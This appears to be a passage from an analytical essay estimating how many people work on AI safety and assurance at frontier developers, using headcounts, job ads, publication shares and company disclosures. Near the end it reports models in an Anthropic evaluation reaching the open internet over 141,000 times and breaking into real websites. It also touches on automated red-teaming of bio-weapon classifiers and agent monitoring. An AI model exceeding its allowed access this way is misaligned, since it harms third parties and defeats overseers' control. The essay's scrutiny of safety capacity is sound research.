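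Ecologists counting wild animals deal with the same problem by making a second list independently and seeing how much it overlaps with the first. Someone could, for example, collect the names of 60 Anthropic employees from the author lists of safety papers. If 40 of them were also on Glass.ai's list, the firm would seem to have found two-thirds of the people it was looking for, and the true number would be 119 × 60 / 40, again about 179. If a quarter of the 119 turned out not to work on safety, the estimate would drop to 134. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. People who publish are probably easier to find online, which would make the estimate too low. The check would take little work, but Olson has not published the names on Glass.ai's list.

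Her main point, that safety staff are a small minority, would hold even if the count were far too low. If Glass.ai had found only one in three of the safety staff at every company, the true total would be about 1,100, or 10% of the workforce. The count does not support a ranking of the companies, however, because the undercount could differ between them. An undercount of that size at Anthropic alone would raise its share from 6% to 18%, while the same undercount at only the other three companies would raise theirs to about 8.5%, above Anthropic's.

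A low headcount is less alarming if a few people can do important work. Olson points out that about a dozen people out of some 4,000 at Google DeepMind did most of the work on protein folding that earned its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize, and that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides Anthropic's model Claude. She offers both as signs of how little companies invest in work they like to publicise, but they are equally good evidence that a small team can achieve a lot. This may apply less to assurance than to research. One person can have an idea that changes a field, but testing a model for every serious risk before a release takes a certain number of hours, and a deadline limits how many of those hours one person can work.

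Not all of the 373 people do assurance work, and Olson doesn't break them down by job type. If one in four did assurance work, there would be about 93 across four of the best-known developers, or about 37 if one in ten did.

### McAleese's count of the field

McAleese aimed to measure the whole field, and developers make up a small part of his table. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as governance. For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* he found organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites himself. He used each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work to make what he called an intuitive guess. His first published totals were 620 FTE in active technical organisations and about 500 in non-technical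 ones.

McAleese later revised the technical total to 604. A reader had noticed that Apart Research, a non-profit research organisation, was listed twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replied that this was a mistake and that he would remove the duplicate. The original rows, including closed organisations, also sum to 649, not the 645 he reported. These errors are minor compared with the uncertainty in his guesses.

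Frontier developers account for 90 of the 620 FTE in the table, or about 15%. The table lists 85 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, 5 at Meta and none at xAI. It lists 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which is more than at any developer.

The table does little to identify assurance staff inside companies, because McAleese put each organisation in a single category. He listed Anthropic under interpretability and OpenAI under the safety of language models. The evaluations category contains only the AI Security Institute and two non-profits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, with 100 FTE between them. Developers employ evaluators too, but if McAleese counted them, he did so under other categories.

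Several readers thought the figures for developers were too low. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few technical safety researchers, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people by then, compared with 30 in the table. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that he might have underestimated companies that had grown so quickly. He also acknowledged that this approach might miss large numbers of staff who worked on safety some of the time. If 200 engineers at Anthropic each spent one day a week on safety, they would supply 40 FTE, as much as his whole estimate for the company. Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic is three times his, and its broader definition probably explains much of the difference.

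A reader who works on technical safety at a university raised a more general objection. He argued that McAleese had actually counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. He said that many others do similar work without the label, for example in university departments and Chinese research institutes, and he expected these omissions to outweigh the opposite error of counting everyone at a safety organisation as a safety researcher. McAleese agreed, saying that his count would miss, for example, a researcher who divides her time between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods. He said he might add a category for such people.

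This objection applies especially to developers, where the same engineer may build a safeguard one month and a product feature the next. The count is best read as the size of the teams that outsiders can recognise as safety teams. It is useful for comparing organisations devoted entirely to safety, but for a company of several thousand people it is closer to a minimum estimate of safety staff.

### Testing the growth rate

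McAleese fitted a curve to his data and found that technical safety staff had grown by 21% a year since 2010. His table gives each organisation's founding year and current staff count but no counts for earlier years, so it can't show whether safety staff at developers grew at that rate. A growth rate for developers would help answer whether safety work is keeping pace with capabilities.

In replies to readers, McAleese explained that he filled the gap by assuming that each organisation had always had its current number of staff. His estimates therefore give Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010 to 2025. His total for 2015 was about 50, more than half of it Google DeepMind's 2025 staff. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people in the world were working on existential risk from AI that year, and McAleese conceded that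 his figure was too high.

Adding up the original rows under this assumption gives 50 FTE in 2010, 108 in 2016, 154 in 2020 and 624 in 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the yearly totals rises by 21% a year, the same as McAleese's published rate. His growth rate therefore comes only from when organisations opened and closed, and includes no hiring by existing organisations.

With this method, new hiring can lower the field's estimated growth rate. Suppose Google DeepMind had doubled its safety team in the past year, so that McAleese entered 60 people instead of 30. He would then have counted 60 people in 2010 as well, and the field's estimated average growth between 2010 and 2025 would have fallen from about 18% a year to 15%.

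For his 2022 count, McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding to its current size. In reply to the reader who remembered 2015, he suggested that it might be more realistic to start each one with a single employee. Applying that assumption to the 2025 table changes the estimates for earlier years a good deal.

| Year | FTE if organisations always had their present staff | FTE if they grew steadily from one person |
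|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 9 |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2025 | 624 | 624 |
| Average yearly growth, 2016 to 2025 | 22% | 38% |

One reader compared McAleese's 21% growth rate for safety with a guess that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, and suggested that safety was growing more slowly. The table is not enough to show which was growing faster, because a different assumption about the past raises safety's growth rate to 38%, within the range guessed for capabilities.

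The choice of assumption also explains a discrepancy that another reader noticed. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he put the number for that same year above 100. The reader suspected that each new count included people the last one had missed, in which case the 2025 count was probably missing many too, and suggested that the true figure might be 50–100% higher. McAleese attributed the increase to a longer list of organisations and a change of model. The change of model is enough to explain it. Assuming steady growth from one person, the longer 2025 list gives only 34 people in 2016, which is consistent with the earlier estimate. The 2025 count may still miss many people, but the increase in the 2016 figure is not evidence that it does.

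A third reader thought the line was levelling off in 2025. McAleese replied that it was only September and that his list did not yet include every organisation that would start that year. In the original table, new organisations add 24 FTE in 2025 and closures remove 25, so the total barely moves. Young organisations are small and hard to find, so the latest year will usually look flat in a dataset like this. Even if Anthropic had doubled its safety staff in those nine months, the end of the line would not have risen relative to earlier years.

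OpenAI's safety research staff may well have grown and then shrunk, a pattern that neither a constant count nor steady growth would capture. The company announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. According to a commenter on the 2022 count, Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, put its size at about 20 people. McAleese's 2025 figure for the entire company is lower, at 15.

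Counts actually made at two different dates are better evidence of growth, and McAleese made counts for 2022 and 2025. His corrected central estimates for 2022 were 10 people at Google DeepMind and 10 at OpenAI. His 2025 figures were 30 and 15, which implies growth of about 44% a year at Google DeepMind and 14% at OpenAI. Had he kept his original 2022 figure of five for each company, the rates would have been about 82% and 44%. A correction of five people therefore changes the growth rate as much as several years of hiring could. McAleese also drew on different material in the two years. For the field as a whole, the rise from 300 to 604 is about 26% a year, and some of it reflects organisations that existed in 2022 but were not yet on his list.

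## Shares worked out from job advertisements and publications

Developers post their job advertisements and much of their research on their own websites, so an analyst can use both without tracking down individual employees. For each source, the analyst collects the items, labels every item as safety or something else, and calculates the safety share from the labels. Labelling can produce large errors when safety items are rare.

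### How labelling errors distort a small share

Suppose a collection of 2,000 papers includes 100 about safety, a true share of 5%. A labeller (a person or a language model) catches 80% of the safety papers and wrongly flags 3% of the others. It flags 80 safety papers and 57 of the other 1,900, or 137 in all. The analyst therefore reports a safety share of 6.85%, and about 42% of the flagged papers are not about safety. The labeller classifies about 96% of all the papers correctly, so a description of the method that gave only that figure could make the estimate seem more reliable than it is.

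With the same labeller, the size and direction of the error depend on the true share:

| True safety share | Reported safety share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.85% |
| 10% | 10.7% |
| 13% | 13% |
| 30% | 26.1% |
| 50% | 41.5% |

The labeller overstates shares below about 13% and understates those above it. It also distorts growth, so if the true share doubles from 5% to 10%, the reported share rises by only 56%.

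An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them. If *c* is the proportion of safety items the labeller catches and *f* is the proportion of other items it wrongly flags, then

true share = (reported share − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example this gives (0.0685 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 5%. To estimate *c* and *f*, somebody has to label a random sample of the items by hand. The correction also assumes that both rates stay the same from year to year. If researchers who don't work on safety start using words such as "alignment" in their titles, *f* and the reported share will both rise.

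Fashions in wording also affect job advertisements. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) found that AI responsibilities were widespread in privacy jobs advertised in the United States in summer 2025. But the researchers had no advertisements from outside privacy for comparison, and they warned that employers may be mentioning AI more often in professional advertisements of every kind. Similarly, if a developer put a paragraph about its safety mission into every advertisement, its safety jobs would be harder to identify.

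### Open roles at the developers

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the roles that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind had open in early March 2026. The largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic was "go-to-market", which covers sales and related work. Its share of open roles had grown quickly over the preceding year, to 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI. Much of the increase came from technical staff who help customers adopt AI, whose share rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

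Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson give no safety share, and readers can't work one out from their categories. An alignment researcher would probably count as research, but an engineer who builds misuse classifiers could count as engineering and an internal auditor as legal or finance. The safety share could therefore be higher than the research share.

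These percentages are based on small numbers of advertisements. OpenAI had 21 open roles related to chip design, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its total, so it was advertising about 700 roles, about 50 of them in research. If one in five of those research roles concerned safety, there would be ten safety roles, or 1.4% of the total. Five more advertisements, which a single manager with a new budget could place, would raise the share to 2.1% and make OpenAI's safety hiring appear to have grown by half.

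The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* is a rough test of whether a second analyst would get the same results. It is undated but probably from around the start of 2026. The article used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read the careers pages of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and sort the roles by function.

| | Denain and Hutcheson | *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* |
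|---|---|---|
| Open roles | about 700 at OpenAI alone (implied) | 708 at three companies |
| Sales and related, Anthropic | 31% | about 40% |
| Sales and related, OpenAI | 28% | about 40% |
| Research roles at OpenAI | about 50 (implied) | 7 |
| Chip roles at OpenAI | 21 | none |

OpenAI may have advertised many more jobs by March, and the two analyses may define research roles differently. But neither seems likely to explain the whole gap between 7 research roles and about 50, so Claude Code may well have missed part of OpenAI's careers page. The newsletter also describes Google DeepMind as the only one of the three companies hiring for hardware, yet it predicts a consumer device from OpenAI because OpenAI was hiring camera engineers. If two analysts can differ by around ten percentage points on sales jobs, which are fairly easy to recognise, they could differ by much more on safety jobs.

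According to the newsletter, Anthropic had the most open safety roles, mainly for machine-learning engineers on its safeguards team. OpenAI had an alignment team but was not publicly recruiting for it, and most of its hiring under "Safety/Security" was for conventional security. These observations cannot be turned into a safety share because "Safety/Security" combines AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, while alignment and interpretability jobs come under "Research".

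The author takes the lack of alignment vacancies at OpenAI as a sign of the company's priorities. But when discussing OpenAI's few research vacancies in general, the author suggests that the teams might be full or hiring through private channels. Both explanations could apply equally well to the alignment team.

### From advertisements to staff

Job advertisements reflect only the hiring that a company plans to do publicly. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet. According to the newsletter, careers pages don't show internal moves or staff who arrive when a company buys their employer. Internal moves may matter a good deal for assurance because a developer nearing a release can reassign engineers to red-teaming within days without advertising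 a post. Employers also often don't publicly advertise jobs for people with many years of experience, according to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a job board covering AI safety.

A snapshot of job advertisements also gives too much weight to jobs that take a long time to fill. For example, a company might hire 10 safety researchers and 40 salespeople a year, with one advertisement per hire. If each safety post stays open for six months and each sales post for six weeks, the company will have about five of each on its website on an average day. An analyst would conclude that it was hiring equal numbers when it was hiring four times as many salespeople. If safety researchers became harder to find, their share of advertisements would rise even as the company hired fewer of them.

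Collecting every advertisement over a long period avoids this problem. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* uses AI safety and security advertisements from the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. AI developers, among which the author includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, placed 645 of them. Anthropic placed 253, compared with 215 from the UK's AI Security Institute.

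Information security was the most common skill that 80,000 Hours listed for the developers' advertisements, at 48.7%, followed by software engineering at 39.2% and research at 37.1%. An advertisement could have more than one skill listed. Much of the apparent safety hiring on this board is therefore probably security work, only part of which counts as assurance.

These figures don't give a safety share either, because the board leaves out the companies' other vacancies. They don't give a headcount, since some employers advertised the same post twice and others used one advertisement to fill several posts. The author thinks this probably didn't affect the results much, which is reasonable for the mix of skills, the subject of the analysis, but less so for the number of people hired. Anthropic's 253 advertisements are more than twice the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found there. Glass.ai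 may have missed many people, Anthropic may have left many posts unfilled, or many of those it hired may have since left.

Changes over time on the same job board are more informative, as long as the standard for selecting advertisements stays the same. 80,000 Hours reported in 2025 that it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind.

### The share of developers' publications

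*How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, published in January 2026, applies the same procedure to research output. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He gave each title to Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, and asked for the probabilities that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety research if its safety probability rounded to one.

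The rounding discards some information. If the model gives a title a 45% chance of being about safety, 30% capabilities and 25% something else, safety is the most likely topic, yet the item counts as not about safety. Adding up the probabilities would have counted it as 0.45 of a safety item. Relying on titles alone also makes mistakes more likely, since researchers often choose catchy titles over descriptive ones.

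The author fitted a spline, a line made of straight segments joined end to end, to the yes-or-no labels for each company. The line shows the estimated probability that an item published at a given time was about safety. By this measure, OpenAI's safety share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly and Anthropic's was falling. The author called the fall at Anthropic "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. He concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from the period around 2023.

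The samples are too small to compare the companies with much confidence. Anthropic's 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year. If half the posts in a year were about safety, the 90% confidence interval for that year alone would extend about 20 percentage points either way. With OpenAI's average of about six posts a year, it would extend about 34 points either way. The spline narrows these intervals by using data from neighbouring years, which assumes that the share changes smoothly. In the LessWrong version, the author added that the companies' 90% intervals overlapped or nearly did.

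The collection had a more serious fault. A reader pointed out that the author had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment site, the only place the company publishes many of its safety posts. The reader listed 15 examples and said there were many others. The 15 included sketches of safety case components and the findings of a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI, so the search had missed some of the work closest to assurance. The author replied that he would probably have to produce a second version.

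A few missing posts would be enough to reverse the trend. Suppose Anthropic's main research page had 20 posts in 2023, half of them about safety, and 30 in 2025, a third of them about safety. The safety share on that page would have fallen from 50% to 33%. But if the alignment site had no safety posts in 2023 and 15 in 2025, the share across both sites would have risen to 56%. The actual numbers may differ, but a company that moves its safety posts to a new site will seem to be losing interest in safety if you count only the posts on the old one.

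The author also suggested that the decline might have occurred because people working on products such as Claude Code published more, while Anthropic's safety research stayed the same size. He recognised that blog posts and indexed papers are not equivalent, and thought that Google DeepMind's share was probably closer to how its researchers divide their time than the other two companies' shares were. He suggested weighting each item by its number of authors to improve the estimates.

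*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) shows how much a publication count depends on which sources the analyst uses. It covers OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025, drawing on 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website and 180 publications (137 preprints and 43 items linked from the site). In July 2025 OpenAI had tagged 52 of its research articles "Ethics & Safety". That is nearly as many as the 59 OpenAI posts of every kind in the study of publication shares, so that study must have used a much narrower selection.

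Using a company's own tags doesn't solve the labelling problem, because the company then decides what counts as safety. OpenAI had tagged another 38 articles in its news section as "Safety", so if no article appears in both groups, 90 of the 424 articles, or 21%, had a safety tag. But Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI had changed its tags over time, so an analyst could get a different answer for the same year depending on when they looked. "Planning for AGI and beyond", a 2023 article, originally had the tag "Safety & Alignment" and now has only "Safety".

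Word counts are an even worse guide to staffing. OpenAI's web articles used "safe" and related words 64 times in 2022 and 687 times in 2024, but that increase doesn't imply that its safety staff grew tenfold.

### Earlier and wider counts of papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic. They found 80 papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 by looking through the companies' websites and searching a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. Because they collected only safety papers, their count can't show what share of the companies' publications was about safety.

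| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Six other topics | 11 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Safety evaluations are the topic closest to assurance work, and three leading developers published nine papers on them in 31 months. The largest topic, human feedback, is the hardest to classify. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed this method for safety, but it also makes chatbots more useful. Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. A stricter count that excluded the whole topic would have included 49 papers instead of 80.

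The first version of the mapping left out some relevant papers because of errors in the code, which Delaney and colleagues corrected in September 2024. The corrected search would still miss a safety paper that the company's website did not link to and whose title contained none of the chosen terms. Stein-Perlman's list of safety publications for AI Lab Watch relies on one person's knowledge of the field instead, so it will have different gaps. A forum post about *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* objected more broadly that counting papers is crude because it ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that never becomes a paper.

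To calculate a share, an analyst also needs the papers that are not about safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Both figures are adjusted for authorship, so a company that supplied two of a paper's four authors receives credit for half a paper. Delaney and colleagues, in their preprint search, would have counted the same paper fully or not at all, depending on who was first author.

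The 16% depends heavily on the labelling. Strauss and colleagues first flagged roughly half the collection by searching titles and abstracts for a long list of words that included "evaluation", "testing", "risk" and "trust". They then used a language model to check these labels, which left 1,178 papers, or 12.5% of the total. Stopping after the first step would have given a safety share about four times as high.

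Before adjusting for authorship, safety papers make up 15.1% of the 2,540 papers the companies published. The published table lists 383 safety papers from companies above a row labelled "All Generative AI" with 2,157. The numbers in the table add up to 9,439 only if the second row leaves out the safety papers, so dividing 383 by 2,157 gives a share that is too high, 17.8%.

This average mostly reflects Google DeepMind's papers, which make up 969 of the companies' 1,527 after the adjustment for authorship, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. If Anthropic's safety share had been 60% instead of 30%, the companies' average would have been only 1.2 percentage points higher. Strauss and colleagues also exclude system cards, which, like model cards, report test results. Excluding them makes sense in a study of research, but they are the main thing that assurance staff publish.

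*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) has the widest of these counts, covering 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,290. These papers come from universities as well as companies, so the increase shows that the field has grown, but not who employs the researchers.

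A language model labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts, and Silva calls the definitions it was given the main design decision. The study's purpose was to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and the definitions separate safety from ethics. Safety covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, while discrimination comes under ethics. Strauss and colleagues include ethics and bias in safety and reliability. A paper about racial bias in a language model used for hiring would therefore raise the safety share in their count and lower it in Silva's.

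The model labelled only 0.5% of 2020 papers as safety papers, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.5% of the other papers that year. If it had wrongly flagged 3% of them, as in the example above, the measured share would have been about 3% even with no safety papers. False alarms may have become more common since, because many more papers are now about language models and use similar vocabulary. But they would have had to become more than ten times as common to account for the whole increase, which seems unlikely.

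### What companies choose to publish

Even with perfect labels, these shares would reflect only what a developer releases. Suppose a company always has 20 safety researchers and 80 capabilities researchers, each of whom writes one paper a year. A change in its publication policy could still change the safety share of its published papers.

| Publication policy | Safety papers | Capabilities papers | Safety share of publications |
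|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Hold back three-quarters of capabilities papers | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Hold back half of safety papers | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| Hold back both | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Companies have reasons to hold back both kinds of paper. Delaney and colleagues note that some safety research makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments. Some researchers also don't want the trouble of writing a paper. Publishing research on resisting attacks can show attackers what they have to defeat, while interpretability research is relatively safe to release. A developer that moved ten people from interpretability to defending its models against attack might therefore publish fewer safety papers with the same number of safety staff.

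Companies appear to have become more selective about what they publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, especially steep at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons, and that its move from pure research to building the Gemini models probably contributed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Conference papers are therefore becoming a less complete record of companies' work.

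Google DeepMind's safety share is particularly hard to interpret. A commenter on *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* pointed out that the company publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to Gemini, which makes its safety share look smaller than it is. Its secrecy about how it improves Gemini makes the share look larger, because capabilities papers are missing from the total. The study's author also reported that safety researchers he knew there were finding it harder to get permission to publish. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is largest.

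The commenter argued that the useful figure would be the fraction of work on frontier language models that goes into safety, and that public data can't provide it because developers publish so little of that work. The author had expected successful capabilities results to become public after about six months. The commenter, who seemed to know the companies better, replied that they rarely share research that improves their best models. If that is right, the capabilities papers in these counts are mostly ones the companies didn't mind sharing, and the safety share could rise simply because they published fewer of them.

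The two methods show opposite trends at OpenAI. The safety share of its publications was rising at about the time 80,000 Hours was seeing fewer safety-relevant vacancies there. Both trends could be accurate, because a team that has finished recruiting stops advertising, and its new members may take a year or more to publish. The same pattern would appear if the team had stopped growing and was publishing work by people who had since left.

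## What developers disclose by choice and under law

Some companies have published their own staffing figures. The clearest are from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and date from 2023 and 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish much more about how they manage risk, partly because of new laws, but the newer documents describe the work without giving the number of people doing it.

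### The early figures

Around 8% of Anthropic's employees were working in "security-adjacent areas" in May 2024, according to the company's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Anthropic was preparing to protect its model weights against theft by non-state attackers, for example by requiring more than one person to authorise access. It expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. It did not define "security-adjacent", and the figure excludes alignment researchers and people who test models for dangerous capabilities, unless they also worked on security.

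The 8% figure is still a useful check on the Glass.ai count. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in February 2026. If the share in security-adjacent work was still 8%, that would be about 160 people, more than the 119 Glass.ai found for safety and security combined. The share may have fallen, contrary to what Anthropic expected, or "security-adjacent" may have included people Glass.ai would not have counted, such as those who manage laptops. But Glass.ai probably also missed many security engineers, who have reason to say little online about what they protect.

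Anthropic gave no staffing numbers for assurance. It named four teams that were building evaluations. One of them, Alignment Stress Testing, also served as a "second line of defense" by challenging the other teams' work. After the Claude 3 Opus evaluations, this team said the tests might not have drawn out everything the model could do, and the board received its comments. Anthropic was also looking for a risk manager and thought it might build an internal audit function "over time", which suggests it had no such function in 2024.

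Five months later, on the page where it logs changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some of the tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work, which gives a team of the same size twice as much staff time for each round. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and that the extra days had produced better tests. A missed deadline can mean too few people or a hard job, but it is evidence of strain, which a figure such as 8% cannot provide.

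Google DeepMind published growth rates for its AGI Safety & Alignment team, which works on technical ways to prevent existential risks from AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) In August 2024 the team reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked how big the team was, one of the writers replied that anything between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The growth rates used one arbitrary boundary, but the writer expected others to give similar results.

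At these two rates, the team grew by 90% in about 20 months, or roughly 47% a year. If it had 30 to 50 people after that growth, it had 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. McAleese's counts for Google DeepMind, 10 people for 2022 and 30 for 2025, imply a similar growth rate, about 44% a year. But both counts look too low. The first is well below 16, and the second equals the bottom of the range the team gave a year earlier, while it was growing fast. He may have missed a similar proportion of the team each time, which would leave the growth rate about right, but with only two counts the agreement could also be luck.

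The range of 30 to 50 excludes people who worked on the safety of current products or on resistance to attacks. A separate team called Gemini Safety did a lot of automated red-teaming, which is assurance work. According to another reply, Google DeepMind usually didn't publish papers about this work because it was mainly operational, so anyone counting papers would have missed it too. The range does include the Frontier Safety group, which ran dangerous-capability evaluations, but the team gave no separate figure for it.

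Microsoft, unlike the other two, distinguished full-time from part-time work. Brad Smith, its president, wrote in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. The company's first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) put the total at more than 400, over half of them full-time. "Responsible AI" also covers fairness and privacy, among other things, so neither total is comparable with Google DeepMind's 30 to 50.

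Microsoft's total responsible AI staff rose by at least 14%, but the number working on it full-time rose by at least 55%, from 129 to more than 200. If everyone else spent one day a week on responsible AI, the combined effort grew from about 173 FTE to at least 240, an increase of 39%. If Microsoft had published only the totals, an outsider would have concluded that the work was growing slowly.

### What the documents of 2026 contain

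Google DeepMind's safety team published its next major update, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), nearly two years after the 2024 post. The update gives neither a headcount nor a growth rate for the team, and it suggests that such figures would no longer measure safety staffing well. In 2024 the team did much of the work under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, but by 2026 that work had spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". Partner teams contributed the research on evaluating cyberattack capabilities and harmful manipulation, and Google's security teams helped build systems that monitor AI agents inside the company.

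Suppose the original team had stayed at 50 people while 100 employees elsewhere in Google began to spend one day a week on risk assessments. Google would have added 20 FTE of assurance work. An accurate count of the team would miss this increase, while an accurate count of everyone involved would overstate it by showing that the number of people had tripled.

Shah and Farquhar also favour approximate measurements that let people make some decisions without an expert. For example, they helped develop a single score for a model's overall capabilities with Epoch AI, and they find it useful for deciding which models most need assessment. Sorting models this way saves skilled labour, but it also makes the number of models a company releases a poorer guide to how many assessors it needs, because some models will receive much less attention than others.

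Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and began to publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap under it. The reports assess the overall risk from the company's models and activities, and the roadmap sets dated goals for reducing that risk. The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has chapters on sabotage by AI models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and appendices on monitoring and the security of model weights, but no section on staffing.

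That report runs to a little over 100 pages. The second, from August, has 186, almost all of them new material, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Somebody had to gather and check that material, so the work behind the reports probably grew in those six months, though page counts are a crude measure of how much. The August report also contains an official review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The review includes one of the concerns that thezvi also raised about the company's alignment tests. A headcount would not include Claude, and few people would call it an independent reviewer.

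The rules for these reports include one staff number. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the full, unredacted text with all employees who held regular clearance. Now it has to share it with at least 200. That is about a tenth of Anthropic's February workforce, but it doesn't measure how many people review the reports, and most of the 200 presumably have other jobs. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps govern the company, has also been able to request an external review of a report. It had not done so for the August report, and thezvi thought it should next time.

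Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives goals and dates but no staff numbers, though its change log shows where resources were short. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase of two experimental security projects from May 15 to September 30 so that the relevant resources could go to a broad programme of security improvements. In October it reported that it had largely achieved the aims of that phase but had done little on physical security controls, "in favor of other work". It had also tested its arguments about its models' alignment less extensively than intended.

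Delays of this kind are better evidence than headcount of whether assurance is keeping up, since they show which work had to wait. But their value as evidence depends on the company's candour and on how ambitious its goals were. A developer that set easy goals could meet them all with a small team and appear to be under no strain.

The roadmap also contains the best evidence that headcounts may soon become harder to interpret. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with participants in its bug bounties, using 8 questions about biological weapons and 3 generations of the classifiers meant to block such questions. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic ran this comparison itself on its own safeguards, so the result warrants some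 caution until others can check it.

Anthropic also aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks on some of its products with little or no human involvement. If it succeeds, the company could employ fewer investigators while doing either more investigation or less. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many cases the system had examined and how often a person had checked its conclusions.

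According to thezvi, Elon Musk said that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, which is consistent with Musk's remark. xAI's safety share would then be 0% if only dedicated safety staff count, or 100% if everyone responsible for safety counts. thezvi thinks a developer needs both a safety department and capabilities researchers who regard safety as a large part of their job.

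### The 150 engineers at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If all 150 counted as safety staff, Glass.ai's count of such staff at the company would rise from 119 to 269 without any new hires, and the safety share would rise from 6% to about 13%.

Most of the 150 probably don't do assurance work. Security engineers mainly build protections, and privacy staff protect users' data. Reliability engineers keep services running. That matters for safety when the service is a misuse classifier or a monitoring system, but their work usually concerns ordinary outages. If a third of the 150 went to security and spent one day in five on penetration tests and audits, the move added only 10 FTE of assurance.

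Events that summer suggest where such engineers could have provided evidence as well as protection. thezvi writes that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone had seen unusual activity in the evaluation environments before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

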